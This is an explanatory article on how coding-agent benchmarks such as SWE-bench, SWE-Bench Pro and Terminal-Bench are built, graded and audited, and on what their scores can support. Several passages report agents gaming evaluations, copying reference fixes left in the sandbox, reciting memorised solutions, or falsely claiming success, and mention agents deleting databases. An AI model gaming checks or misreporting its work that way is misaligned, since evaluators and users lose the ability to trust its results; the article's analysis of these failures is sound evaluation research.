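# Evaluating coding agents: what counts as evidence of a capability, and how the test environment limits the conclusion

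## What a coding-agent evaluation consists of

A coding agent is a language model with software that lets it read and edit files and run commands over many steps. To evaluate one, a tester gives it a programming task in an isolated computer environment, lets it work until it stops or reaches a limit, and grades the final state of the environment, usually with tests the agent could not see. The score is the percentage of tasks the agent passes. Two widely used benchmarks (published sets of tasks with a fixed grading method) show the main designs. SWE-bench takes its tasks from bug reports in open-source projects, and Terminal-Bench has tasks to complete at a command line.

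### The parts and their names

The scaffold is the software around the model. It holds the prompts, defines the tools, controls how much of a long session stays in the model's context (the text the model can take in at once), and sets the rule for stopping. A scaffold can be very small. The SWE-bench website lists mini-SWE-agent, which is about 100 lines of Python, at 65% on one version of the benchmark in July 2025. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineering teams, evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the scaffold and the model together. The SWE-bench leaderboard likewise ranks whole systems, and it has a separate ranking, called Bash Only, for comparing the language models themselves.

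A second layer of software, the evaluation harness, starts the environment, runs the agent, enforces limits and calls the grader. Many writers also call the scaffold a "harness", which often causes confusion. Most of the other terms have alternatives too.

| Term | Meaning | Other names in use |
|---|---|---|
| Task | An instruction, a starting environment and a criterion of success | problem, instance |
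| Scaffold | The software around the model: prompts, tools, context management, stopping rule | agent harness |
| Sandbox | The isolated container or virtual machine in which the agent works | environment |
| Run | One attempt by one agent at one task from a fresh start | trial |
| Transcript | The full ordered record of a run: inputs, model outputs, tool calls, results and grading | log, trace, trajectory |
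| Grader | The procedure that turns the end state of a run into a score, usually hidden tests | verifier |
| Reference solution | The known correct answer, often the fix that the project's developers merged | gold patch, oracle solution |
| Evaluation harness | The infrastructure that starts the sandbox, runs the agent, enforces limits and calls the grader | harness |

### One task, from bug report to grade

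Matplotlib is a Python library for drawing plots. A user reported that its function `pyplot.subplots` raised an error when passed 1 or 0 for the arguments `sharex` and `sharey`, which control whether neighbouring plots share an axis. The user had expected 1 and 0 to work like True and False. The developers agreed and merged a fix. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) turned this report and fix into a task and printed it with its solutions.

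Each task in the benchmark came from a pull request, the bundle of changes that a contributor submits to a project for approval. Changes to test files became the hidden tests, and all other changes became the reference solution. The instruction was the text of the bug report (the "issue"), without comments posted after work on the fix had begun, because those could give the solution away. The starting state was the repository at the commit, or saved version, on which the fix was based.

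They then ran the tests twice, once without the fix and once with it. A test that fails the first time and passes the second is called a fail-to-pass test, and it shows whether the bug is gone. A test that passes both times is a pass-to-pass test, which checks whether a repair broke something else. The Matplotlib task has one fail-to-pass test and 39 pass-to-pass tests. They discarded candidates with no fail-to-pass test, because the grader could not have distinguished a repaired repository from an untouched one. Of the 93,139 pull requests from 12 Python projects, 2,294 became tasks.

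An old version of a repository runs only with the language version and libraries that suited it at the time. Benchmark builders therefore package each task as a container image, a frozen file system that holds the operating-system packages, dependencies and code. Every run starts from a new copy. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) had engineers build the images by hand for *SWE-Bench Pro*, a later and harder benchmark of the same type. They ran the tests several times against the reference solution and discarded any task that did not pass consistently. Even a finished image may not behave the same on another tester's machines. On its page *SWE-bench Verified*, the research organisation Epoch AI reports results on the 484 of that benchmark's 500 tasks that it could validate on its own infrastructure.

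Once the agent starts, the model produces a command, the scaffold executes it in the sandbox and returns the output to the model as text, and the model chooses its next command. In an invented run on the Matplotlib task, the agent executes the example from the bug report and gets an error whose traceback names a line in `gridspec.py`. It opens that file and finds that the code converts `sharey` only if the value is a Boolean, so it skips the integer 1. The agent changes the condition, executes the example again without an error, runs the existing tests for subplots, and stops.

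The grader receives a patch, a text file that lists the lines added and removed. In the procedure of Jimenez and colleagues, the evaluation harness resets the repository to its starting commit, installs it, applies the hidden tests, applies the patch and runs the tests. The task counts as solved only if every fail-to-pass and every pass-to-pass test passes, with no partial credit, and a test that does not appear in the output counts as failed. In one of their experiments, Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, wrote 110 patches that solved their task. Another 26 fixed the reported problem but scored the same as an empty patch because they broke a test that had passed before.

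Claude 2 solved the Matplotlib task with a different patch from the developers'. It extended the old condition so that the values 1 and 0 also qualify, while the developers made the code treat anything other than a text string as true or false. If a user passes the number 2, the developers' version accepts it and Claude 2's still rejects it, but no graded test checks this case. Grading by tests is meant to leave an agent free to solve a problem in its own way, but it establishes that a patch is correct only in the cases the tests cover.

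Most tasks are larger than this one. In the original SWE-bench, the average repository has 438,000 lines of non-test code, and the average reference solution changes 33 lines in 1.7 files. In SWE-Bench Pro, the average solution changes 107 lines in 4.1 files. The instructions are also longer. In addition to a problem statement, the agent receives a list of requirements and the names of any new functions or classes that the hidden tests call.

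### Terminal tasks

People wrote Terminal-Bench's tasks by hand rather than starting from merged fixes. Version 2.0 has 89 tasks, which include compiling programs, configuring systems and training models. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists four components for each task: an instruction in ordinary language, a container environment, a test suite and a reference solution. These components are similar to SWE-bench's, but the two benchmarks differ greatly in what the grader examines.

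A SWE-bench patch contains only changes to the repository's files. If the harness grades it in a clean copy, the packages the agent installed and the processes it left running do not affect the result. The first SWE-Bench Pro harness instead ran the tests in the sandbox the agent had just used. A Terminal-Bench grader inspects the container as the agent left it. If the task is to set up a server, the configuration files, installed software and running process are all part of the answer, and there may be no source code to compare. *MetaPI* (2026), which reuses Terminal-Bench for security research, reports that the harness copies the tests into the container only after the agent has finished, and that the run earns 1 if the whole suite passes and 0 otherwise.

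The scaffold also affects what the agent can do from one command to the next, even when the tasks come from the same benchmark. *MetaPI* runs Terminal-Bench tasks with each command in a fresh shell and a limit of 120 seconds per command. Files written in one step remain in the next, but a change of working directory is lost. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) describes using Terminus-2, the scaffold distributed with Terminal-Bench, which sends keystrokes to a single terminal session. Because that session stays open, a change of directory persists.

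### Why this differs from scoring a text answer

In a conventional test of a language model, every model answers the same question, and the tester compares each answer with a key. In a coding-agent evaluation, the agent's later inputs depend on its earlier actions. Each command can change the files, and the agent reads the command's output before it acts again, so two runs that start from the same image may face different problems ten steps later. A mistake can compound as the run continues, but the agent may also see the error message and correct the mistake by trying something else.

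The result of a coding-agent evaluation can depend jointly on the model's habits and the machine's memory, which doesn't happen in a text-answer test. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an example from Terminal-Bench, a task called `bn-fit-modify` that involves fitting a statistical model called a Bayesian network. Some models start by installing the usual Python libraries for data science. This works with generous memory, but with a tight limit the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library and never reach the limit.

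An agent's closing message is also poor evidence of what it did. Anthropic's guide describes a flight-booking agent that ends by telling the customer the flight is booked. In the guide's terms, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. For the same reason, a grader for a coding agent checks the code or the machine and can ignore the agent's claim of success.

SWE-bench was originally closer to the older kind of test. In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues gave each model the issue and the text of some files, and the model had to reply with a single patch without running any code. Claude 2 solved 1.96% of the tasks when a keyword search chose the files, and 4.8% when it received exactly the files the developers had edited. The paper suggested that models might do better if they could run their fixes against existing tests and revise them. Agents that can do this now solve more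 than 80% of SWE-bench Verified, a screened subset of the same tasks. It is hard to tell from these figures how much of the rise comes from running and revising code, because the models also improved greatly over the same years and the screening removed many defective tasks.

### From score to capability to use

A score is the share of tests that a particular agent passed in a set of runs, on particular tasks and under particular limits. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes three further inferences that people want to make. The first is from the score to a capability, here the ability to repair software of a certain kind. Measurement theory calls this a question of internal validity. The second is from the capability to usefulness in real work, which is a question of external validity. The third is from the capability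 to safe deployment, which needs separate evidence because an agent may reach a correct result through a harmful action.

Both steps can fail on the Matplotlib task. A pass is weak evidence of ability if the agent copied the developers' fix from somewhere in the sandbox, or if the fix was in the model's training data. A fail is weak evidence of inability if the container crashed, or if a hidden test required a detail missing from the bug report. Even if the pass is genuine, a maintainer might still reject the patch. Jimenez and colleagues thought the developers' version was more concise and readable than Claude 2's, and the tests don't measure either quality.

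The test conditions also affect the second step. Deng and colleagues state that because their agents receive the requirements and the interface, the scores reflect the ability to implement a change from a detailed description, not the ability to resolve ambiguity. A company whose bug reports are short and vague will learn less from such scores than it may expect. *TerminalWorld* (2026) raises a similar objection to earlier terminal benchmarks, whose tasks often differ from developers' everyday terminal work.

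The boundary between one step and the next depends on the claim. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of a token budget (a cap on how much text the model may process and produce) that cuts a run short. The cap makes the measurement of capability invalid if the claim is about what the agent can do at all. If the claim is only about what the agent can do under this cap, the measurement is sound, and the remaining doubt is whether real users would work under the same cap.

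### The benchmarks so far, and who relies on them

SWE-bench appeared in October 2023. In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks chosen from 1,699 of the originals after three software engineers had reviewed each one. SWE-Bench Pro followed in September 2025 with 1,865 tasks, 731 of them public. On 23 February 2026 OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting Verified scores because of faulty tests and signs that models had trained on the solutions. It recommended Pro instead. In July 2026 OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that the best pass rate on Pro's public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The company estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan,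 Da and colleagues (2026) have since published a repaired set of 642 tasks. The leading agent, Claude Opus 5 in the Claude Code scaffold, solves 99.4% of them.

These reversals matter because people act on benchmark scores. Dan and colleagues observe that practitioners choose models and scaffolds by their SWE-Bench Pro scores, and Kirgis and colleagues find that benchmark scores inform decisions on release, funding and deployment. Developers also use them to judge risk. OpenAI tracks dangerous capabilities in its models under a policy called the Preparedness Framework, and its *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) described the ability to complete software engineering tasks unaided as a key component of the "Medium" risk level for model autonomy. A buyer loses money mainly when a score is too high, but a safety team is worse off when a score is too low, because it may then release a model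 whose abilities it has underestimated.

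## Deciding what claim the evaluation must support

A tester should write down the claim before choosing the tasks, because evidence that settles one claim may be useless for another. Kirgis and colleagues argue that when reading transcripts, the burden of proof depends on the goal of the analysis. A few confirmed incidents are enough to establish that a coding agent sometimes deletes databases, and the main risk is missing one. But to establish that a certain habit makes an agent fail more often, the analyst must keep both false alarms and missed cases low, since either would bias the estimate.

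### Five claims and one observation

Suppose an agent attempts one task 20 times and the grader passes 14 of the runs. Someone could cite this result to support any of five claims.

| Claim | Least evidence that supports it | What defeats it | What 14 passes in 20 runs show |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent did this at least once | One pass, with a transcript that shows the agent doing the work | The grader accepted a wrong result, or the agent found the answer instead of working it out | Supported, once someone has checked one of the passes |
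| It succeeds at a stated rate in a stated setup | Repeated runs, all of them counted, with an interval and a description of the setup | Dropped runs, invalid passes, or a change of model, scaffold or limits | Supported for this task only: a rate between about 48% and 85% |
| Agent A is better than agent B | Both agents on the same tasks under the same conditions, with a gap larger than reruns produce | Unequal conditions, or a gap that reruns could explain | Nothing, because agent B has no runs |
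| The agent cannot do this | Repeated failure on solvable tasks, despite a serious effort to get the agent's best performance | One valid pass, or failures with some other cause | Refuted for this task by one checked pass |
| The result will hold in real work | Tasks sampled from that work, or a measured link between scores and results at work | Differences between the tasks and the work that affect success | Nothing without further evidence |

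A claim that an agent did something at least once needs no statistics, and failures on other attempts do not count against it. It is much weaker than a claim that the agent is reliable. If runs are independent, an agent with a true success rate of 70% passes at least one of five attempts 99.8% of the time, which is the relevant figure for a security team that expects an attacker to retry. The same agent passes all five only 17% of the time, which matters to a company that wants to leave it unattended.

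The range from 48% to 85% is a 95% Wilson interval, a standard way to express the uncertainty in a proportion. It covers only chance variation between runs of this one task. A claim about a kind of work needs many tasks of that kind, no matter how many times the agent attempts each one. Dan and colleagues report the same kind of interval for each combination of model, reasoning effort and scaffold on their 642 tasks. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol in the Codex scaffold solves 95.5% of them, with an interval from 93.6% to 96.8%.

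Comparing agents takes more data than people expect. If agent B passed 11 of 20 runs (also invented), the gap would be 15 points, but the standard error of that gap is also about 15 points, so two equally good agents would often differ by as much. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) measured this variation by running seven models in three scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, then repeating runs with nothing changed. On the 45 tasks in the two hardest difficulty bands, a typical rerun changed the outcome of 13% of tasks. With that much variation, a comparison on 45 tasks detects a true gap of 13 points only about half the time. A comparison on 445 tasks detects a gap of about 5 points four times in five.

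A difference that is statistically significant in a single run can also lose significance when runs are combined. With the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of each other in the first run on the 445 tasks. In the second run, the scaffold mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant gap. Over both runs combined, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

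Claims about what an agent cannot do, or how well it would do real work, go beyond what happened in the runs. An agent that failed might have succeeded with a better prompt or a larger budget, and tests don't measure some qualities of the work, as with the Matplotlib patch.

### Task validity and outcome validity

All five claims assume that passes and failures mean what they appear to mean. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) divides this assumption into two conditions. Task validity holds if an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the capability the task is meant to test. Outcome validity holds if the grader's result correctly indicates whether the agent solved the task.

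τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, is an example of failed task validity. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer asks for something impossible, such as a change to a ticket that does not allow changes. The agent should refuse, and the grader checks that the booking database is unchanged. An agent that does nothing also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes these tasks without knowing any of the airline's rules. Its 38% score is higher than the 35% scored by an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

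KernelBench shows a failure of outcome validity. Agents write code for graphics processors, and the grader compares its output with that of a correct program on random inputs. The inputs varied in value but never in shape or memory layout, so code that would fail on other shapes could pass. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this raised the measured rate of correct code by 31 percentage points. Graders can also reject correct work. In the browser section of OSWorld, a test of computer use, changes to live websites broke 13 of 46 tasks and lowered one agent's score by 28 points.

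The boundary between the two conditions is not sharp. Zhu and colleagues introduce the τ-bench defect as a failure of task validity and later list it under their checks for outcome validity. Either way, the grader must require something that an idle agent does not produce, such as a clear refusal. Running the evaluation more times fixes neither kind of failure, because it only narrows the confidence interval around a wrong number.

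### Does an honest pass count if cheating was possible?

*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a condition on the whole evaluation procedure, called protocol validity. The protocol includes the environment, the information the agent can reach, the scoring, and the checks that the agent earned its credit. It is valid only if success still requires the intended capability. This is half of what Zhu and colleagues require, because it prevents agents from passing without the capability but allows agents that have it to fail.

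Shao and colleagues reason from what an agent is able to do. An agent trying to raise its score can use any action the protocol does not prevent, including searching, caching results and reading files, which are ordinary parts of programming and may break no rule. If one of these actions is enough to pass, it has become part of the task, and a pass no longer implies that the agent has the capability. This holds even if today's agents overlook the shortcut, because a stronger agent may find it.

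A transcript can show that a run is good evidence of a capability even when the protocol is invalid. Suppose the sandbox contained a readable copy of the developers' fix, but the transcript shows that the agent never opened it, traced the error and wrote its own repair. The run is still good evidence that the agent can repair this bug. When Shao and colleagues audit individual runs, they likewise do not invalidate a run because of an exposed file that the agent never used. They call a score misleading only if the protocol's defect led to credit that the agent's work did not justify.

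The reply works well for the claim that the agent did something at least once, but less well for a success rate. Suppose the transcripts show that 5 of the 14 passes in the invented example came from copying the fix. The remaining nine passes give a rate of 45%, but the agent might have solved some or all of the other five by itself, so the rate without the shortcut could have been anything from 45% to 70%. The tester has to remove the fix and run the task again to find out. Comparisons between agents are even less reliable, because one agent may take the shortcut on tasks that the other solves by itself.

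Transcripts are also incomplete evidence of honesty. Shao and colleagues' automated judge found only 29 of the 38 cases of copying that people had labelled by hand, and an agent that remembers a solution from training can reproduce it without opening any file. In one benchmark, the evaluator gave full credit to an invalid submission, which can happen even when the agent does nothing suspicious.

Kirgis and colleagues reject the view that shortcuts should count because "a win is a win". They argue that a benchmark exists to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, and a shortcut may stop working after a small change in the environment. This is right for answers left in a sandbox, but other cases are less clear. One task that Shao and colleagues audited asked for a sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts any list of a given length in order. The agent reproduced the best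 solution, which was public, and Shao and colleagues classed its full score as misleading. That is fair if the score is meant to show that the agent can discover algorithms, but less so if it is meant to show that the agent can deliver a working sorting network, because a competent engineer would also use a published one.

Protocol validity is therefore the right standard for a published benchmark, because its users will compare scores without reading transcripts. A tester who has read the transcript of every passing run can still draw conclusions from an imperfect protocol, but only about those runs.

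### Whether the score measures the thing named

Every task in a benchmark can be sound and the benchmark can still have the wrong name. If it consists of 500 well-graded bug fixes in Python, it measures bug fixing in Python, and calling the result "software engineering ability" requires further evidence. Psychologists call this question construct validity, the construct being the ability that the score is supposed to represent. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, applies three of their tests to AI agents:

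- Content validity asks whether the tasks cover the whole ability or only the parts that are easy to grade.
- Criterion validity asks whether the score correlates with an outside measure, such as performance after deployment.
- Convergent and discriminant evidence asks whether the score agrees with other measures of the same ability and differs from measures of unrelated ones.

Caban also argues that the effects of defects multiply. If an evaluation loses 30% of its validity to defects in its tasks, 20% to defects in its simulated users and 25% to defects in its grading, at most 42% remains (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75). He presents this as a heuristic, and it is unsuitable for correcting scores because most coding evaluations have no simulated users, and one defect can raise a score while another lowers it.

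Current coding benchmarks give little help with construct validity. *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (Berndt, Ralph and colleagues, 2026) examines the nine benchmarks in the developers' reports on Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. Eight had enough documentation to show what they were meant to measure, but only DeepSWE and SWE-bench Multilingual stated it explicitly. For the other six, the researchers had to infer it from the tasks. Five of the eight report only a pass rate. FrontierCode and SWE-Atlas add rubrics, some for qualities such as maintainability, and Vibe Code Bench reports how many of a web application's workflows succeed.

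The researchers then checked which facts the seven benchmarks with suitable public data record about each task. Six record the repository, four the programming language, and two the difficulty. Task categories are also hard to compare, because SWE-Atlas sorts tasks by activity, such as refactoring, while SWE-Bench Pro sorts them by area of knowledge, such as databases. These gaps matter most for claims about real work. For example, a company that writes mainly Go wants the result on Go tasks, but if the benchmark doesn't record the language, the company must work it out from the repositories or patches.

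Berndt and colleagues call their study preliminary. One author extracted the constructs with help from a language model, and the team did not audit how each benchmark's makers had validated it. They conclude that passing tests is evidence of the ability to implement a change, and that understanding requirements, designing a system, reviewing code and maintaining it may be separate abilities. They do not conclude that any of the nine benchmarks is invalid.

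### The model or the whole system

Many leaderboards list only a model beside each score. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that people read the same score as a property of the model, as a measure of progress on the benchmark, or as a property of the agent they might deploy. They argue that only the last reading is well defined.

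Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that benchmarks should measure the whole system because that is what people use, but they object to crediting the resulting scores to the model. The team works at Tessl, a company that has built and released software for coordinating coding agents. They point out that Claude Opus 4.6 scores 58.0% on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard in Claude Code and 79.8% in another scaffold, ForgeCode. Because the model is the same, its ability cannot explain the gap of almost 22 points. They want every submission to state the versions of the model, scaffold, environment and dataset, and to include at least one test in which something other than the model changes.

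The leaderboard probably exaggerates how much the choice of scaffold matters in general. Different organisations built these agents, so the entries may differ in more than scaffold design. Liu and Han cite another comparison in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. In their own controlled test, no scaffold led consistently. Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points across four models. On the hardest tasks, changing the scaffold altered 13% of outcomes, the same as a rerun, while changing the model altered 26%. Some pairings of scaffold and model did show large effects. OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B, but with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash it led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks.

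Zhang and colleagues make the stronger claim that on long tasks, the scaffold often accounts for at least as much variation as the model. They limit this claim to leading models of similar ability, and Liu and Han's seven models differ too much as a group to test it. On the 45 hardest tasks, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B passes between 10 and 15, and Claude Opus 5.5 passes between 36 and 38. Four of the others are closer together, with averages of about 19 to 24 tasks across the three scaffolds. The gap between the best and worst scaffold for a single one of these models ranges from 2.5 to 6.5 tasks. The two effects are similar in size, but on so few tasks chance could account for much of both. These results are a good reason to disclose the scaffold every time, but they only weakly support the view that it usually matters more than the model.

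The usual remedy is to hold the scaffold constant. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) argues that a comparison of models is valid when the scaffold is fixed, and otherwise mixes the effects of the model and the scaffold. Zhang and colleagues accept this design but note that the resulting ranking holds only for the chosen scaffold. They also recommend a factorial design, in which every model runs in several scaffolds and the tester reports how much of the variation comes from the model, the scaffold and their combination.

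A ranking can change with the scaffold. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a small experiment on τ-bench in which GPT-4o tied with Claude Haiku 4.5 in one scaffold, tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in another and came last in a third. Each combination had only 15 tasks and one run, so chance may explain the changes. A finding cited by Liu and Han gives a firmer reason for caution. Models fine-tuned on transcripts from one scaffold lost up to 29 points in a different one, so testing every model in the same scaffold can favour a model trained to use it.

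The right evaluation design depends on the claim. A company choosing a tool needs the score of the complete system it would buy, including that system's scaffold and limits. A researcher who wants to know whether new training improved a model should keep the scaffold fixed, and preferably repeat the comparison with a second scaffold. To support a claim that a model cannot do something, evaluators should test it with the scaffold that suits it best, because a scaffold shared across models may hide an ability the model has.

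## Writing tasks and graders that agree

A coding task's grader should accept any solution that does what the instruction asks and reject any that does not. Dan and colleagues adopt this rule in their repair of SWE-Bench Pro. To check a task against it, a reviewer has to read the instruction and the grader side by side, because even a clear instruction and a thorough test suite make a bad task if the tests require a different program from the one the instruction describes.

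Tasks built from merged fixes often break this rule because no one wrote their parts to fit together. OpenAI observes in its audit of SWE-Bench Pro that open-source developers settle many details in long discussions and write tests to validate one specific change. They have little reason to make those tests accept other correct solutions. Hand-written tasks have defects too. Terminal-Bench 2.0's tasks went through human review, audits by language models and attempts to exploit them before release. Within months of the release, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) counted more than 50 open reports of defective tasks in *Benchmarks as Software*.

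### How tasks and graders come to disagree

The instruction often leaves out a requirement that the tests check. Pylint, a program that checks Python code, includes a tool that draws class diagrams. A user reported that the tool ignored type hints, and the report became a task in SWE-bench Verified. The developers' fix added a function named `get_annotation`, which the hidden tests import but the report never mentions. An agent can correct the diagrams and still fail with an import error because it gave its function another name. In another Verified task, from the mathematics library SymPy, the instruction describes only one bug, but the tests cover all three that the developers fixed in the same pull request. OpenAI, which gives both examples in its audit of Verified, calls the Pylint tests too narrow and the SymPy tests too wide.

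An instruction can also contradict the tests. In a SWE-Bench Pro task from the project `webclients`, a function's argument is an `Element` according to the instruction, but the test passes it a `Document`. An agent can therefore fail by relying on the stated type or pass by ignoring it.

Other instructions give part of the answer away. In a task from the encrypted email service Tutanota, the instruction named the function and the decryption call where the agent had to update the error handling. The task meets the rule above because its instruction and tests agree, but it measures less than it should because finding that code is part of the work. The repaired instruction describes only the required behaviour: the application must raise its own corresponding error when the cryptography library raises one. Bercovich (2026), in *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task*, argues from more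 than a year of writing and reviewing such tasks that most people write them like prompts, to help the agent succeed, when they should be testing whether it can.

Tests that check too little let incorrect code pass. One SWE-Bench Pro task asks for a cache in Flipt, a server that switches software features on and off. The graded tests cover only the error paths, so a cache that never stores or returns anything passes. Missing tests can be harder to notice when a change affects other code. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a task from the web framework Django in which the tests check the output of the function `escape()`. A second function, `urlize()`, processes the escaped text and needs a matching change, but no test runs `urlize()`, so a patch without that change passes.

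Faulty grading code can produce the wrong grade even when the instruction and tests agree. In another Flipt task, every correct solution updates a sample configuration file that the hidden tests also change. The old grader could not apply the test changes over the agent's edits, so 44 runs by Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 failed. The error can also favour the agent. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, a broken build left the grader for the `overfull-hbox` task without the correct answer to compare against. The average pass rate fell from 53% to 37% after the repair.

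A task that was valid at release can become invalid later, which Buchanan and colleagues call task drift. Terminal-Bench 1.0 had a task called `download-youtube`, but YouTube kept changing its protections against automated access, so a solution that worked one day might not work the next (Terminal-Bench, 2025).

### What grading errors do to a score

Let *c* be an agent's true success rate, meaning the share of its runs that satisfy the instruction. Let *f* be the share of correct work that the grader fails, and *g* the share of wrong work that it passes. Then:

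observed pass rate = *c*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *c*)*g*

The first term is correct work that passes, and the second is wrong work that passes. With invented values of *f* = 0.15 and *g* = 0.05, an agent with a true rate of 80% scores 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 69%. An agent with a true rate of 90% scores 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 77%. Both scores are too low, and the gap between the agents shrinks from 10 points to 8. In general, the true gap is multiplied by 1 − *f* − *g*. A perfect agent would score only 85% here, so progress could appear to stall when many of the remaining failures were correct solutions that the grader rejected.

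A tester who knows *f* and *g* can recover the true rate:

*c* = (observed pass rate − *g*) / (1 − *f* − *g*)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which statisticians developed for imperfect screening tests. *SALUS* (2026) uses it to estimate the share of faulty tasks in benchmarks for writing database queries. People label a random sample of 200 tasks to measure an automated auditor's error rates, and the formula uses those rates to correct the share of all tasks that the auditor flags. For one version of the benchmark BIRD, the corrected estimate is about 39% faulty tasks, with an interval from 33% to 45%. The same method would work for a coding grader if people checked a random sample of runs that included both passes and failures.

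The correction assumes that the errors affect every agent equally, which is doubtful when task descriptions omit requirements that the tests check. The tests for one Django task in Verified require an `edit_only` parameter, which the task does not explicitly ask for. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. Suppose such recall reduces *f* from 0.15 to 0.05 (again an invented number) for the agent whose true rate is 80%. Its score rises from 69% to 77%, the same score as the agent whose true rate is 90%.

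### What the audits found

The broadest audit is by Zhu and colleagues, who wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist after studying 17 widely used benchmarks and earlier reports of faults, then applied it to ten of those benchmarks. The checklist covers task validity, outcome validity and reporting, and a benchmark gets one point for each item it satisfies. Seven benchmarks had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had weaknesses in reporting. These counts show that defects are common among well-known benchmarks, but they don't distinguish a benchmark with one bad task from one with a hundred.

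The measured effects are more informative and vary greatly, even within one benchmark. The idle agent that passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks passes only 6% of its retail tasks, because fewer retail customers ask for something impossible. In CVE-Bench, which tests attacks on web applications, the grader for one attack looked for a certain command in the database log without checking that the database had executed it. This flaw raised measured success by about 33 points.

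Two checks on the list take little effort. One is to supply a reference solution that runs automatically, which shows that the task is solvable. The other is to look for odd results in a pilot. If agents keep failing an easy task, it may be impossible, and if they succeed only on hard tasks, those tasks may have a shortcut.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified covered the 138 tasks that the company's model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they flagged. They found material flaws in 59.4% of these tasks: 35.5% had tests that were too narrow, 18.8% had tests that were too wide, and 5.1% had other faults.

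The 59.4% applies only to the audited sample, which OpenAI chose from tasks that a model had trouble with. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. The full share may be higher, since the audit did not cover the other 362. Tasks whose tests reject correct work often look difficult and enter the sample, while tasks whose tests accept almost anything look easy and stay out. The audit is therefore evidence about *f* but gives little information about *g*.

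Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, looked for the opposite error on the same benchmark. They had a language model write tests for untested code near each fix. They then had it write plausible but wrong patches that passed the tests, and added more tests to catch these. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of 11,041 previously passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

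If the stronger tests are right, and the original tests failed no correct work, that agent produced wrong work on 37.8% of the tasks. It passed anyway on 16.6% of all tasks, so *g* was about 0.44, much larger than the invented 0.05 above. That figure depends on who decides what counts as wrong. In Yu and colleagues' example, a Django task requires a change in how the database password reaches another program. The developers' fix converts the password to text first, and the new test uses a numeric password. Twenty-five patches that omit the conversion pass the old tests and fail the new one. Numeric passwords do not appear in Yu and colleagues' summary of the issue, so the new test arguably enforces an unstated requirement. They tried to prevent this by having models identify and loosen tests that depended on the developers' implementation. An earlier method, UTBoost, had strengthened the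 tests of only 10 tasks, compared with about 250 in Yu and colleagues' work.

Adding tests can therefore both lower *g* and raise *f*. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, warn about this trade-off after reviewing 33 studies and audits of how researchers judge patches. In one of those studies, 45 of 177 patches judged correct differed in their code from the developers' version, and some changed different places in the program. When a patch behaves differently from the reference solution, Wu and colleagues recommend having a reviewer decide whether the requirement permits the difference.

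OpenAI used language models and engineers in parallel to look for broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. An automated filter read the instructions, tests and past attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Investigator agents with access to the repository then examined each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final judgment. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers also reviewed each of the 286 flagged tasks and together identified 249 as broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

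The two reviews differed most on tests that check too little. Engineers chose this as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agent review. Both figures could be too low, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. The engineers may also have judged more harshly because they knew a filter had flagged every task they reviewed, although they had to form their own view before reading its analysis.

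Terminal-Bench 2.0 is the only one of these cases in which the auditors repaired the tasks and reran many agents on both versions. Buchanan and colleagues had one agent collect evidence on each task from its files, past runs and user reports. A second agent identified the defect and proposed a repair, and a third challenged the diagnosis and ran the reference solution. The maintainers made the decisions and repaired 28 of the 89 tasks. Of those 28, 16 had tests that didn't match the instruction, 12 had drifted, and 8 had problems with their environment or resources. Some tasks had more than one of these defects.

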